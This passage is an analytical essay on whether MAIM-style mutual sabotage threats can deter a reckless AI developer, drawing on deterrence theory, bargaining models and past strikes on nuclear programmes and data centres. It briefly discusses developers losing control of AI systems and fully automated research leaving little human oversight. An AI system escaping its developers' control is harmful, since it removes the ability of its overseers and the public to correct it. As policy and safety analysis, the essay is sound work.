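| Weapons do not launch themselves | Developers may lose control of AI systems | No, but it gives rivals another reason to act |
| Both sides understand the standoff | Governments do not yet widely understand it | Yes |

The reply therefore disposes of two objections, about tracing attacks and surviving a first strike, and leaves four standing.

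There is also a deeper difference, because under MAD a state could safely wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows this with a simple model. A state that launches a nuclear first strike wins a prize V if it destroys its enemy's weapons, which happens with probability π. Otherwise it suffers destruction D, and it pays a cost I in either case. If waiting has a value of zero, because peace continues, the strike is attractive only when the prize is greater than

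V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must exceed 102 to justify a strike with an even chance of success, and 910 if the chance is one in ten. When both sides have secure weapons for retaliation, π is close to zero and hardly any prize is large enough. In the paper's model of an AI race, however, neither side can feel safe while the other continues, because a state that waits is dominated if the leader succeeds and shares in the catastrophe if the leader fails to control its system. If waiting were worth, say, −50 instead of zero, the prize needed at a one-in-ten chance would fall from 910 to 410.

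Mazarr concludes that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. MAIM needs both sides to be able and willing to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is a form of pre-emption. They hope it would hold for some years, until governments could agree on a more stable arrangement that they could verify.

### Whether the rival's survival is at stake

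China would have little reason to risk a war over Calder if it expected to catch up soon. China was only about six months behind the United States when Wildeford and Delaney wrote. They add that China could probably steal the weights of an American system, and that it could protect enough of its nuclear weapons to deter even an opponent with superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal from methods that might seem to threaten it. Mazarr expects progress to be gradual, with fields advancing at different times and discoveries taking years to become usable weapons or products. In that case, no single moment would give one state control over the rest.

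Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated research could turn a lead of months into a decisive one. They point out that most frontier companies plan to automate their research, and argue that governments cannot base their security on the hope that these companies are wrong. But these plans don't show that the results will come fast enough to overwhelm a nuclear power.

This premise depends on what governments believe, so the critics could be right about the technology but wrong about how states would behave. As Rendall and colleagues note, even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Governments could also underestimate a rival's project. Delaney (2025) reports in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that influential people in China are more likely than influential Americans to doubt that present methods will lead to superintelligence.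 If those methods did work, China might recognise the threat too late.

### Noticing the project in time

A government that threatens sabotage has to know when to act, and Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that governments could tell. They can observe chips and data centres, but these may be poor measures of progress towards superintelligence. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials because better algorithms had allowed the company to use much less computing power than they expected. A government that watches hardware might miss such an advance. It might also see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake this for a bid for dominance.

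Governments would have many places to watch. Arnold counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some spread over several sites. Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate, though many publish their models. Each side would also try to deceive the other about its progress. Espionage could raise tensions too, because a spy who can see how far a project has progressed can probably also steal from it. If China caught an American agent inside a laboratory, it could hardly be sure that the agent was only there to check for danger.

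Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. That answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would work, since a government that cannot tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones will still attack ordinary projects or miss dangerous ones.

Even with better intelligence, a state would need a red line, a stated limit whose crossing is meant to trigger a response. Abecassis applies seven conditions for successful deterrence, drawing on works such as Mazarr's. Three concern the red line: nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing it, and the deterring state can both monitor it and explain it clearly. The state must also have the means and the will to carry out its threat. The target must stand to lose more than it would gain by crossing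 the line, and must take those losses into account.

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is fully automated AI research by a large fleet of AI systems. Abecassis thinks this comes too late, because the dangerous capability would already exist and an intelligence explosion might follow before rivals could respond. Arnold notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have the explosion lasting months to years, which is long enough to interfere. If three steps of the escalation ladder each took a month of warnings, action and waiting for a reply, the ladder would work in a year-long intelligence explosion but be useless in one that lasted two weeks.

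A developer could also approach this red line gradually, a tactic that strategists call salami slicing. Suppose Calder's AI systems do 30% of its research work in spring, 60% in summer and 90% in autumn, while a few employees still sign off the results. Calder could say at every stage that people were in charge, and China would struggle to say when the work became fully automated. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building new systems.

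Deterrence may not require precise red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, and that no rival seems willing to test the limit. Delaney observes that Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but would probably be bolder if it knew there would be no response. These examples, however, involve acts that everyone recognises as hostile, whereas every frontier developer automates research for ordinary commercial reasons. A vague threat against automating research therefore leaves all of them unsure whether they are the target.

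Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the proposal for obtaining them circular. China would gain access to American projects by threatening to sabotage the dangerous ones, but it needs that access to know which ones are dangerous. It could threaten something else instead, such as harmless AI projects or unrelated assets, but the United States would probably resist that as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to start with their own spies and move gradually to agreed inspections. This is possible, but the standoff would then be most prone to error in its early years.

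Abecassis would move the red line much earlier, to advanced chip manufacture or the concentration of chips in data centres. Foreign governments could see a 25,000-chip cluster more easily than they could judge the work inside it, and would have months to respond. But this line would also halt many harmless projects, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow ordinary AI development to continue.

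### Disabling the project for long enough

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that today's AI projects are highly vulnerable. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers could not easily move them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that developers would rather spend on research.

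Sabotage can damage an AI project without stopping it. Abecassis explains that developers track a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Suppose Calder saves a copy every day and takes two weeks to notice that somebody has corrupted its run. Each successful attack would set it back two weeks plus the time for repairs, so an attacker would need about a dozen successes to delay the project by six months. Physical damage would last longer, but a developer with several sites could continue elsewhere. Even the Stuxnet worm, malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached.

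Abecassis has also seen the problem in tabletop exercises, in which participants play the governments and companies involved. In two games, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and both projects continued at a slower pace. He had not yet seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development in a game. He calls the sample limited, and the result partly reflects what the participants and organisers assumed about sabotage.

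Sabotage may also become harder over time. A reader commenting on Delaney's review calculates that if the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a training run that costs a billion dollars today will cost about $4 million in five years. A government could hide such a project much more easily. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that AI may improve defences against cyberattack and other covert methods. States would then have only missiles to threaten each other with, a situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider dangerously unstable.

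How long the delay needs to be depends on its purpose. If China is six months behind and wants to avoid American dominance, a six-month delay might be enough for it to catch up. China might not even have to damage anything. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending the MAIM paper, argues that stealing a rival's weights counts as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap. If the aim is to prevent a careless developer from losing control of its system, theft doesn't help, and a delay helps only if somebody uses the time to make the system safer.

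### Whether the target believes the threat

A state's threat to attack may not be believed even if the state has the means to carry it out. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, three RAND researchers, raised this objection in an early response to MAIM, and Mazarr restates it. They argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that either would start a war based on unreliable intelligence about a rival's progress.

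The target can make threats of its own. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this would treat China's threats as a bluff. Existing norms also favour the developer, since most people regard training an AI system as ordinary business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage.

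Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change once security officials understand what is at stake, and point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that a state could show its resolve by escalating gradually rather than beginning with a missile. Intelligence and military agencies already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks.

This is a good answer for the lower steps, but it is hard to reconcile with another of their claims, that MAIM does not require a target to know who sabotaged it. An anonymous attack can slow a project, but it is much less useful as a warning. If a training run fails for no obvious reason, Calder may blame its own engineers, and the American government will not learn that China has a red line or that Calder has crossed it. To send a message, China would have to reveal its involvement and risk retaliation. Threats of minor sabotage are therefore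 easy to believe, but they may do too little, and threats that could stop a project are much harder to believe.

### Whether the target holds back

Rehman and his co-authors argue that the United States might continue even if it believed the threat, because halting a project would be about as bad for it as having the project destroyed. A developer in Calder's position might also continue. Its chips cost around $780 million. If its founders valued success at $100 billion and counted only the chips as a loss, the project would be worth attempting with any chance of success above 0.8%, so sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time to deter them.

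Hendrycks and Khoja have a partial answer, which is to threaten only projects that use especially risky methods, such as fully automated research. A developer that gave up those methods could keep the rest of its programme, so it would have something to lose by defying the threat. Abecassis adds that governments often dislike risk and may decline a gamble even when it looks favourable. But he notes that the proposal describes the stakes as total, with world dominance on one side and subjugation on the other. Leaders who accept that description may take risks they would normally refuse. Mazarr sees a further incentive to hurry, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack might be able to prevent it.

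A target could also try to make sabotage fail. Wildeford and Delaney outline a strategy in which the United States promises massive retaliation, protects its data centres and conceals its progress. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a MAIM regime without clear agreement on red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening would consume resources and slow the project, and that a state which refused all negotiation while fortifying its data centres would reveal its hostile intentions. The second point is doubtful, because a company might fortify its data centre only against thieves or terrorists, and a foreign government would see the same walls and guards as at a project seeking dominance.

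### One critic's estimate

In December 2025, Delaney, who wrote the earlier critique with Wildeford, reduced the argument to three claims and estimated the probability of each, with China as the state that attacks and the United States as the leader in AI. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He thought that if China did expect this, there was a 60% chance it would take effective action, and that if it did, there was a 60% chance the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Together, these give about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

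Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. However, he counts China's action as effective only if it has already caused a delay of that length. By that definition, the chance of a six-month delay is 42%, the product of the first two figures, and 25% is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States also gives way. The 42% is the relevant figure for slowing a project, while the 25% is more useful for judging whether a stable standoff would follow.

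Readers of the essay disagreed with him in both directions. One put the chance of low-level Chinese sabotage at 95% but the chance of direct strikes at only 20%, and expected persistent cyberattacks to delay superintelligence by a few years at most. Another thought 70% was too high for the first claim, because senior party officials would find the idea outlandish. These are all personal judgements, as there are no past cases of AI deterrence to base them on. They are still useful for showing where the disagreement lies. Chinese interference with American projects is much easier to imagine than a lasting settlement resulting from it.

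### Restraint and resilience as an alternative

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, instead of threatening to sabotage them. Under this arrangement, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, each country would watch the other closely, and the United States would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall far behind. Most of the effort would go into resilience, including improving cybersecurity, protecting power and water systems, and preparing to operate through disruption.

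*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar approach. It aims to deter conflict by making the American AI industry better able to withstand an attack. Mueller also wrote RAND's early response to MAIM with two co-authors.

These proposals conflict with MAIM over data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to remain visible and vulnerable, while Mazarr wants to hide, disperse and harden them. His approach would make an attack less tempting and a false alarm less likely to start a war. It depends heavily on his expectation that AI will advance gradually. He acknowledges that a single dramatic threshold could change how both governments see the danger, and that there is too little trust for promises alone to be enough.

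Restraint has another weakness as a way of containing a reckless developer. Mazarr would coordinate with China on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and work on controlling AI systems at home. But if Calder were careless and its government tolerated this, a rival that kept its promise could only negotiate and prepare for the damage.

### Threats against a careless developer

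MAIM could deter even founders who see no danger, if the threat were triggered by something they could not dispute, such as running a large cluster without an inspection. But founders who dismiss the risk of losing control might misread a Chinese threat as an attempt to hold back a successful competitor. The threat could even persuade them that their project was more valuable than they had thought. They would probably ask Washington for protection.

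Washington's response matters because MAIM is a bargain between governments, and Calder is a private company. The American government lacks the legal power to stop Calder's training run, though it might seek that power in a crisis. Delaney expects it to become more involved in AI development if China begins to sabotage American projects. Abecassis worries that it would instead leave companies free to continue, because any intervention might ruin the country's chance of winning. China could threaten other American assets to force the government to act, but this would also punish the careful laboratories for what Calder had done.

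The larger problem is that a threat meant to deter a bid for dominance is aimed at whoever has a long lead, and a developer's lead has little to do with how careful it is. The defender of MAIM who commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay says that rivals have less reason to attack if the gap between them stays small. Two reckless developers, one in each country, could therefore advance side by side without giving either government that reason to intervene. A careful developer with a long lead would be in greater danger of attack than a careless developer without one.

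Hendrycks and Khoja can reply that their main red line, fully automated AI research, covers both dangers, because crossing it could give a state a decisive lead and would leave people with very little oversight of the systems being designed. They argue that even the state's allies would be alarmed, since they would also suffer if it lost control. The threat of sabotage could therefore address both ambition and carelessness in a developer that, like Calder, intends to automate its research completely. It would do nothing about a developer that lost control of a less capable system before reaching that point, or one that used an approved method without testing the results.

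Threats also work differently against ambition than against carelessness. A government that wants dominance has chosen that goal and can give it up if the threatened consequences are too severe. A careless developer does not intend to lose control of its system and expects its plan to succeed, so a threat to punish it for losing control gives it no reason to change the plan. A threat to punish it for skipping safety tests would give it a reason, but outsiders would need access to the project to find out how well its staff test their systems. Inspectors would therefore be more useful against carelessness than the spies MAIM would begin with.

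Threats could make the problem worse. A developer that fears an attack may rush to finish before it comes, hide its work from outsiders who might have noticed a fault, and spend money on guards that it could have spent on testing. Hendrycks and Khoja count the cost of protection as a benefit because it leaves less for research and slows the project. But managers who are short of time and money can cut safety work as easily as research, and founders who see safety as marketing would probably cut it first.

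Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the best opposing case. They argue that mutual deterrence would slow both countries' projects and so prevent the race pressures that make developers careless. This would help most with a developer that takes risks because it fears being overtaken, since a credible limit on its rivals would give it time to be careful. But Calder's founders take risks because they see no danger, and they would probably use the extra time to build a larger system. If they also ignored the threat of sabotage, China would have to carry it out or let them continue.

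## Whether attacks on rival programmes work, and whether they lead to war

If China attacked Calder's data centre, the outcome would depend on how long the damage delayed the project and how the United States responded. No government has openly attacked another country's AI project to stop it, but several have attacked nuclear programmes. In 2026, drones and missiles hit commercial data centres during a war.

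### Attacks on nuclear programmes

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The reactor had not yet started up, and Iraq never replaced it. The UN Security Council condemned the raid, but Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not strike back.

Scholars disagree about how Israel's raid on the reactor affected Iraq's chances of getting a bomb, because Iraq went on to build a secret programme to enrich uranium. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a weapons programme in earnest. Dan Reiter, another political scientist, estimated that the programme's staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid.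 Inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found it much closer to a bomb than foreign intelligence services had thought. Defenders of the raid reply that Hussein already wanted nuclear weapons and, without the raid, would also have had a working reactor. Nobody can measure any delay, because nobody knows what Iraq would have done if Israel had not attacked.

Israel's attack on a reactor in the Syrian desert in September 2007 had a clearer result. Syria did not retaliate and, as far as outsiders know, did not build another reactor. Syria had relied on North Korean help and had little expertise of its own. Calder would be more like Iraq, because its engineers would still know how to build the system after losing the data centre.

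Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant by changing their speed while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. In 2012 the New York Times reported that Obama administration officials put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at 18 months to two years, although other experts doubted this. In a 2013 RUSI Journal article, Ivanka Barzashka found the evidence of damage inconclusive and argued that Stuxnet might even have benefited Iran, which went on enriching uranium and learned where its security was weak. Iran didn't go to war over the worm, but many analysts saw cyberattacks on dozens of American banks between 2011 and 2013 as retaliation. American prosecutors later accused Iranian hackers of those attacks.

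The strikes on Iran since 2025 have been far larger. Israel attacked from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency, leaked within days, put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, but the Pentagon soon said one to two years.

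Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar. At the end of June the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran and the agency agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void ten weeks later, according to the text of the agency's latest report published by the Iranian outlet Tabnak (*متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*, 2026).

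The agency has since lost track of Iran's uranium. Before the strikes it carried out inspections almost every day and estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان* (2026). The agency usually counts about 42 kilograms per bomb, so that would be enough for ten if Iran enriched it further. In November 2026 the agency could not say where this stockpile was, or exactly where to find an enrichment plant in Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, when the bombing began. Tabnak points out that none of this proves that Iran has diverted material to weapons.

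Eight months after the first campaign ended, the United States and Israel began a second war against Iran. President Trump has repeatedly said that its purpose is to stop Iran from making a nuclear weapon, but Asharq Al-Awsat reports that no talks on limiting the programme have started since. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The 2025 strikes certainly destroyed Iranian equipment and delayed the programme, but they also ended the inspections that would have shown how long the delay was.

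An attack on Calder could have the same effect. If Chinese inspectors had been visiting the data centre under an agreement, an attack would probably end their visits, and China would know less about whatever Calder built next.

### When governments consider an attack

For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled every case they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, so that governments that held back were also included. Their statistical tests found that a state was more likely to attack or seriously consider it when the two states had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged widely, and when the state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic. *Attacking the Atom* (2011), by the same researchers, examined the results of attacks and found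 that some delayed a programme while others achieved little.

The United States and China fought each other in Korea, and their foreign policies differ widely. All three conditions would hold if Washington considered attacking a Chinese AI project, and two would hold if Beijing considered attacking Calder. But nearly all the nuclear programmes in this history belonged to states that did not yet have nuclear weapons, so the pattern may not apply to two states that already have them.

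In what may be the closest historical parallel, the United States considered destroying China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, before China could test a bomb, but decided against it. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together, but Khrushchev showed no interest. Robert Johnson, a State Department official, argued that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power less than people feared, because American nuclear superiority would deter China from using it. An attack would gain a few years at most and might miss unknown facilities. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. China first tested a bomb a month later.

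The test showed that American targeting might have been unreliable. Analysts had expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. Bombing the suspected plutonium plant might therefore have started a war without preventing the test. The worst American fears about a nuclear China did not come true, and in 1972 President Nixon visited Beijing. This case shows that officials with the same intelligence could disagree about whether a rival's success would be a catastrophe, though it does not show that such fears are always exaggerated.

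### Data centres hit in wartime

On 1 March 2026, the day after the second war with Iran began, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud computing provider. A drone strike nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), it was unclear at the time whether Iran had aimed at the company. Cruise missiles struck the Bahraini site months later, and Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

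The damage lasted much longer than an ordinary outage. On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not restart several sites in Bahrain and one in the Emirates (Arab News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*). It was still trying to restore two other Emirati sites. Some customers had kept their data only in the affected places and lost it permanently (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

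Six and a half months is nearly as long as Calder's planned training run, so Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that data centres are highly vulnerable looks right, at least for buildings without air defences. However, AWS says that most of its customers were able to resume work in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach. Calder could recover its weights in the same way, but 25,000 spare chips would be harder to find than somewhere to run a website.

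Governments also adapt. Emirati officials have hinted at building data centres underground, and could place anti-drone defences beside them. An underground site would cost even more, but if the Emirates found it worth the money for commercial computing, a superpower might too for a project it considered vital. These attacks show how much damage drones can do, but they took place during a war, so they don't show whether a similar attack in peacetime would start one.

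### Why a state might start a costly war

War destroys wealth and lives, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why they may fail to find one. One reason is what he called a commitment problem. A state that is about to become stronger might promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is stronger. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight before then.

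Suppose China now holds 50 of the 100 units of whatever it and the United States are competing over, such as wealth, territory or influence. It expects to keep only 10 if the American project succeeds. A war now would stop the project but leave China with 30 units after wartime losses. If China thinks the project will succeed with probability b, it expects 50 − 40b units by waiting. War is the better choice only when that is less than 30, which happens when b is greater than 0.5.

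A deal would be better for both sides than a war. The United States could promise to leave China 35 units after succeeding, which is more than China would get by fighting, and the United States would avoid its own losses from fighting. But it could then take 90 units instead, and China would be too weak to object. The promise fails even if the American president means it, because China can't be sure that the president or a successor will keep it.

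The example assumes that an attack always stops the project, but the record of attacks on nuclear programmes suggests otherwise. Suppose instead that an attack works with probability s. If it fails, China has lost 20 units to the war and still faces the same chance of losing 40 more. Attacking is then worthwhile only when b × s is greater than 0.5. If the attack has a 60% chance of working, b must be above 0.83, and if the chance is 50% or less, attacking is never worthwhile.

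Governments can change these numbers. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller sorts ways of averting an attack into three groups. The target can protect its project to make an attack less likely to work, threaten retaliation to make the attacker expect to suffer more, or offer inducements, such as shared technology, to make waiting more attractive. The table applies each to the example.

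| Change to the example | China attacks only if b is greater than |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.5 |
| Protection cuts an attack's chance of working to 60% | 0.83 |
| Retaliation leaves China with 20 units after a war | 0.75 |
| Retaliation leaves China with 5 units after a war | Never |
| Shared technology leaves China with 25 units if the project succeeds | 0.8 |

The fourth row represents a war that might become nuclear. Five units is less than the 10 China would keep if it waited and the American project succeeded, so attacking would not be justified even if China were certain the project would succeed. The arrangement in the last row works only if China believes it will receive the technology, which brings back the commitment problem. The United States could reduce that problem by sharing technology before its project finished, so that China would not have to rely on a promise.

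A government that hardened Calder's data centre to discourage a Chinese attack would make war less likely in this example, but it would also make a careless project harder to stop, because China is one of the few outsiders willing to interfere with it.

### How much depends on what leaders believe

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. They work through three scenarios and find the probability of war low in absolute terms. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive military action.

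Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) sets out in *Import AI 430*. The first is the size, speed and duration of the shift in power that a state expects. The second and third are how well an attack would work and what it would cost. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict is coming anyway, either as a war or as extreme demands from a rival that has grown stronger. In the example above, the first variable determines how far China falls from its 50 units, and the second and third determine s and the cost of war. The fourth matters because leaders who expect to fight eventually will compare a war now with a worse war later, instead of with peace.

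For AI, much depends on the first variable. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, as most technologies have, a government that has fallen behind has time to catch up and little reason to attack. An attack becomes more likely if leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever is first. Leaders will have to judge this before anyone can test it, as Kennedy's and Johnson's officials did with the Chinese bomb. Two governments with the same intelligence about Calder could therefore reach opposite decisions. With the original numbers, a leader who put the project's chance of success at 40% would expect 34 units from waiting and hold back, while one who put it at 60% would expect 26 and attack.

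RAND has seen a milder version of this in exercises where participants advised the American government on its response to AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, one that would bypass the government's usual procedures. The exercises were discussions and involved no weapons, but the participants differed because of their beliefs about the technology.

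This makes it awkward to warn governments about AI. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that informing leaders about how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack a rival. But keeping them uninformed would make a reckless developer harder to contain, because a government that doubts the danger won't regulate Calder either. Leaders who hear only that an AI project could bring dominance have a reason to race or attack. Warning them that a careless project could harm its own country as well as its rivals might lower that risk, because it gives them a reason to restrain the project at home.

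Burdette and Demelash also think preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, so the state that already has AGI may be more tempted to attack than the state that fears falling behind. This makes sense, because the leader would have seen the technology work and so would be less likely to doubt that a rival could succeed. It might also have better weapons. But bombing competitors would do nothing to contain the leading state's own developers. If Calder were the first to build AGI, American attacks on rival states' programmes might protect the reckless project.

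Kreps and colleagues disagree among themselves about how speed affects these beliefs. Sarah Kreps, who also worked on the nuclear studies, thinks most of the danger lies in a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge one another, so she argues that faster and more transparent development could be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, considers speed itself dangerous because competitors skip safety work to keep up. Kreps may be right that uncertainty makes states more afraid of one another, but Brundage's concern matters more for a careless developer, since reaching AGI sooner would give Calder even less time for testing. It is also unclear why hurried competitors would become more transparent.

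### Whether nuclear-armed states would take the risk

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war over AI work that looks harmless. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers without direct evidence of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Attacking data centres would also mean attacking a nuclear-armed state. Yet they also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A government might take a similar risk if a rival seemed about to gain a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI systems were already in an intelligence explosion.

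They also describe how war could start through misjudgement. AI capability can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, so two governments may disagree about which of them is stronger. One may have secretly compromised the other's computers, leaving both confident of winning. Taiwan and its chip factories add to the danger, because the United States and China could already fight over the island. A race for AI might turn a crisis there into a war that neither government had planned as an attack on the other's AI programme.

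Much depends on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. Fearon argues in Kreps and colleagues' collection that it could not. A successful first strike would have to find and destroy nearly every weapon at once, with no realistic way to test the plan beforehand. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random and keep its command systems off the internet. Delaney concludes that swarms of tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. If both are right, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an invasion and would have less reason to attack first. Brundage and Mueller add, however, that leaders might not believe this.

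Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman draw a stronger conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). People who favour racing commonly assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If both assumptions hold, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes, so the assumptions used to justify racing also imply that it will probably provoke conflict. Rendall and colleagues are less sure, largely because they doubt the second assumption. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction has no reason to attack, but it also has little reason to race. Racing would be safest for a country whose leaders believed in superintelligence while their rivals did not, but a public race would probably convince the rivals too.

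Researchers also disagree about whether the two powers could agree to stop. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins by treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other, whether or not the other cooperates. In this model, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two sides sabotage each other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated encounters or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the competition even less stable. Katzke and Futerman instead see a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it could be sure that the other was doing the same.

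The difference depends on how a country fares if it races while its rival holds back. Suppose each country scores 3 if both hold back. If racing alone scores 4, because the winner dominates, each has a reason to race even when it trusts the other to hold back. If racing alone scores 2, because the winner may lose control of its system or provoke an attack, neither has a reason to race unless it expects the other to. Inspections could then solve much of the problem by showing each government that the other was holding back. If racing alone scores 4, the countries would also need a way to punish whoever raced. The lower score is more accurate when developers are careless, because a system out of control would harm its owner too. But a government whose developers dismissed that danger might still believe the higher one.

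### From centrifuges to data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues are partly right that AI projects are easy to sabotage, since data centres are above ground, while Iran put some of its centrifuges under a mountain. But data centres also differ from enrichment plants in ways that reduce the lasting benefit of an attack.

Iran's missing uranium has been a problem for inspectors even though Iran can only move it or use it up. Calder can also copy its weights. If it kept a hundred copies and an attacker destroyed 99 of them, Calder would still have the system.

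The chips themselves may also be easier to replace than the damage suggests. Suppose the number of AI chips in the United States doubles every year, and an attack destroys 90% of them but leaves the factories running. New deliveries would restore the earlier total in about 11 months. Without the attack, the country would have had four times that total after two years. A project that needed that many chips would be delayed by only three and a half months. The losses matter less over time because deliveries grow each year. Washington could shorten the delay further by giving one project first claim on the surviving chips.

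Attacking the chip factories would have a longer-lasting effect, but many of them are in Taiwan, where an attack would cut off chip supplies to much of the world and could bring in American forces. It would also do little about a project that already had enough chips.

Civilian use makes data centres harder to attack without harming bystanders. Few people outside Iran's nuclear programme relied on the centrifuges at Natanz, whereas the strikes on AWS destroyed the data of customers who had no part in the war. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so telling them apart would require intrusive monitoring. An attacker might know which building it had hit and still be wrong about the work inside. People who lost hospital records or bank services would see the strike as an attack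 on their country, and their government would face pressure to retaliate.

A government whose AI programme was attacked would probably have nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran could not threaten to destroy the countries that attacked them, yet the strikes on Iran still led to missile fire across the region. Before attacking a data centre, China or the United States would have to consider whether the other might mistake a cyberattack or an incoming missile for the start of a larger attack. This risk favours small, deniable sabotage like Stuxnet, which is also the kind of attack whose effects are most disputed.

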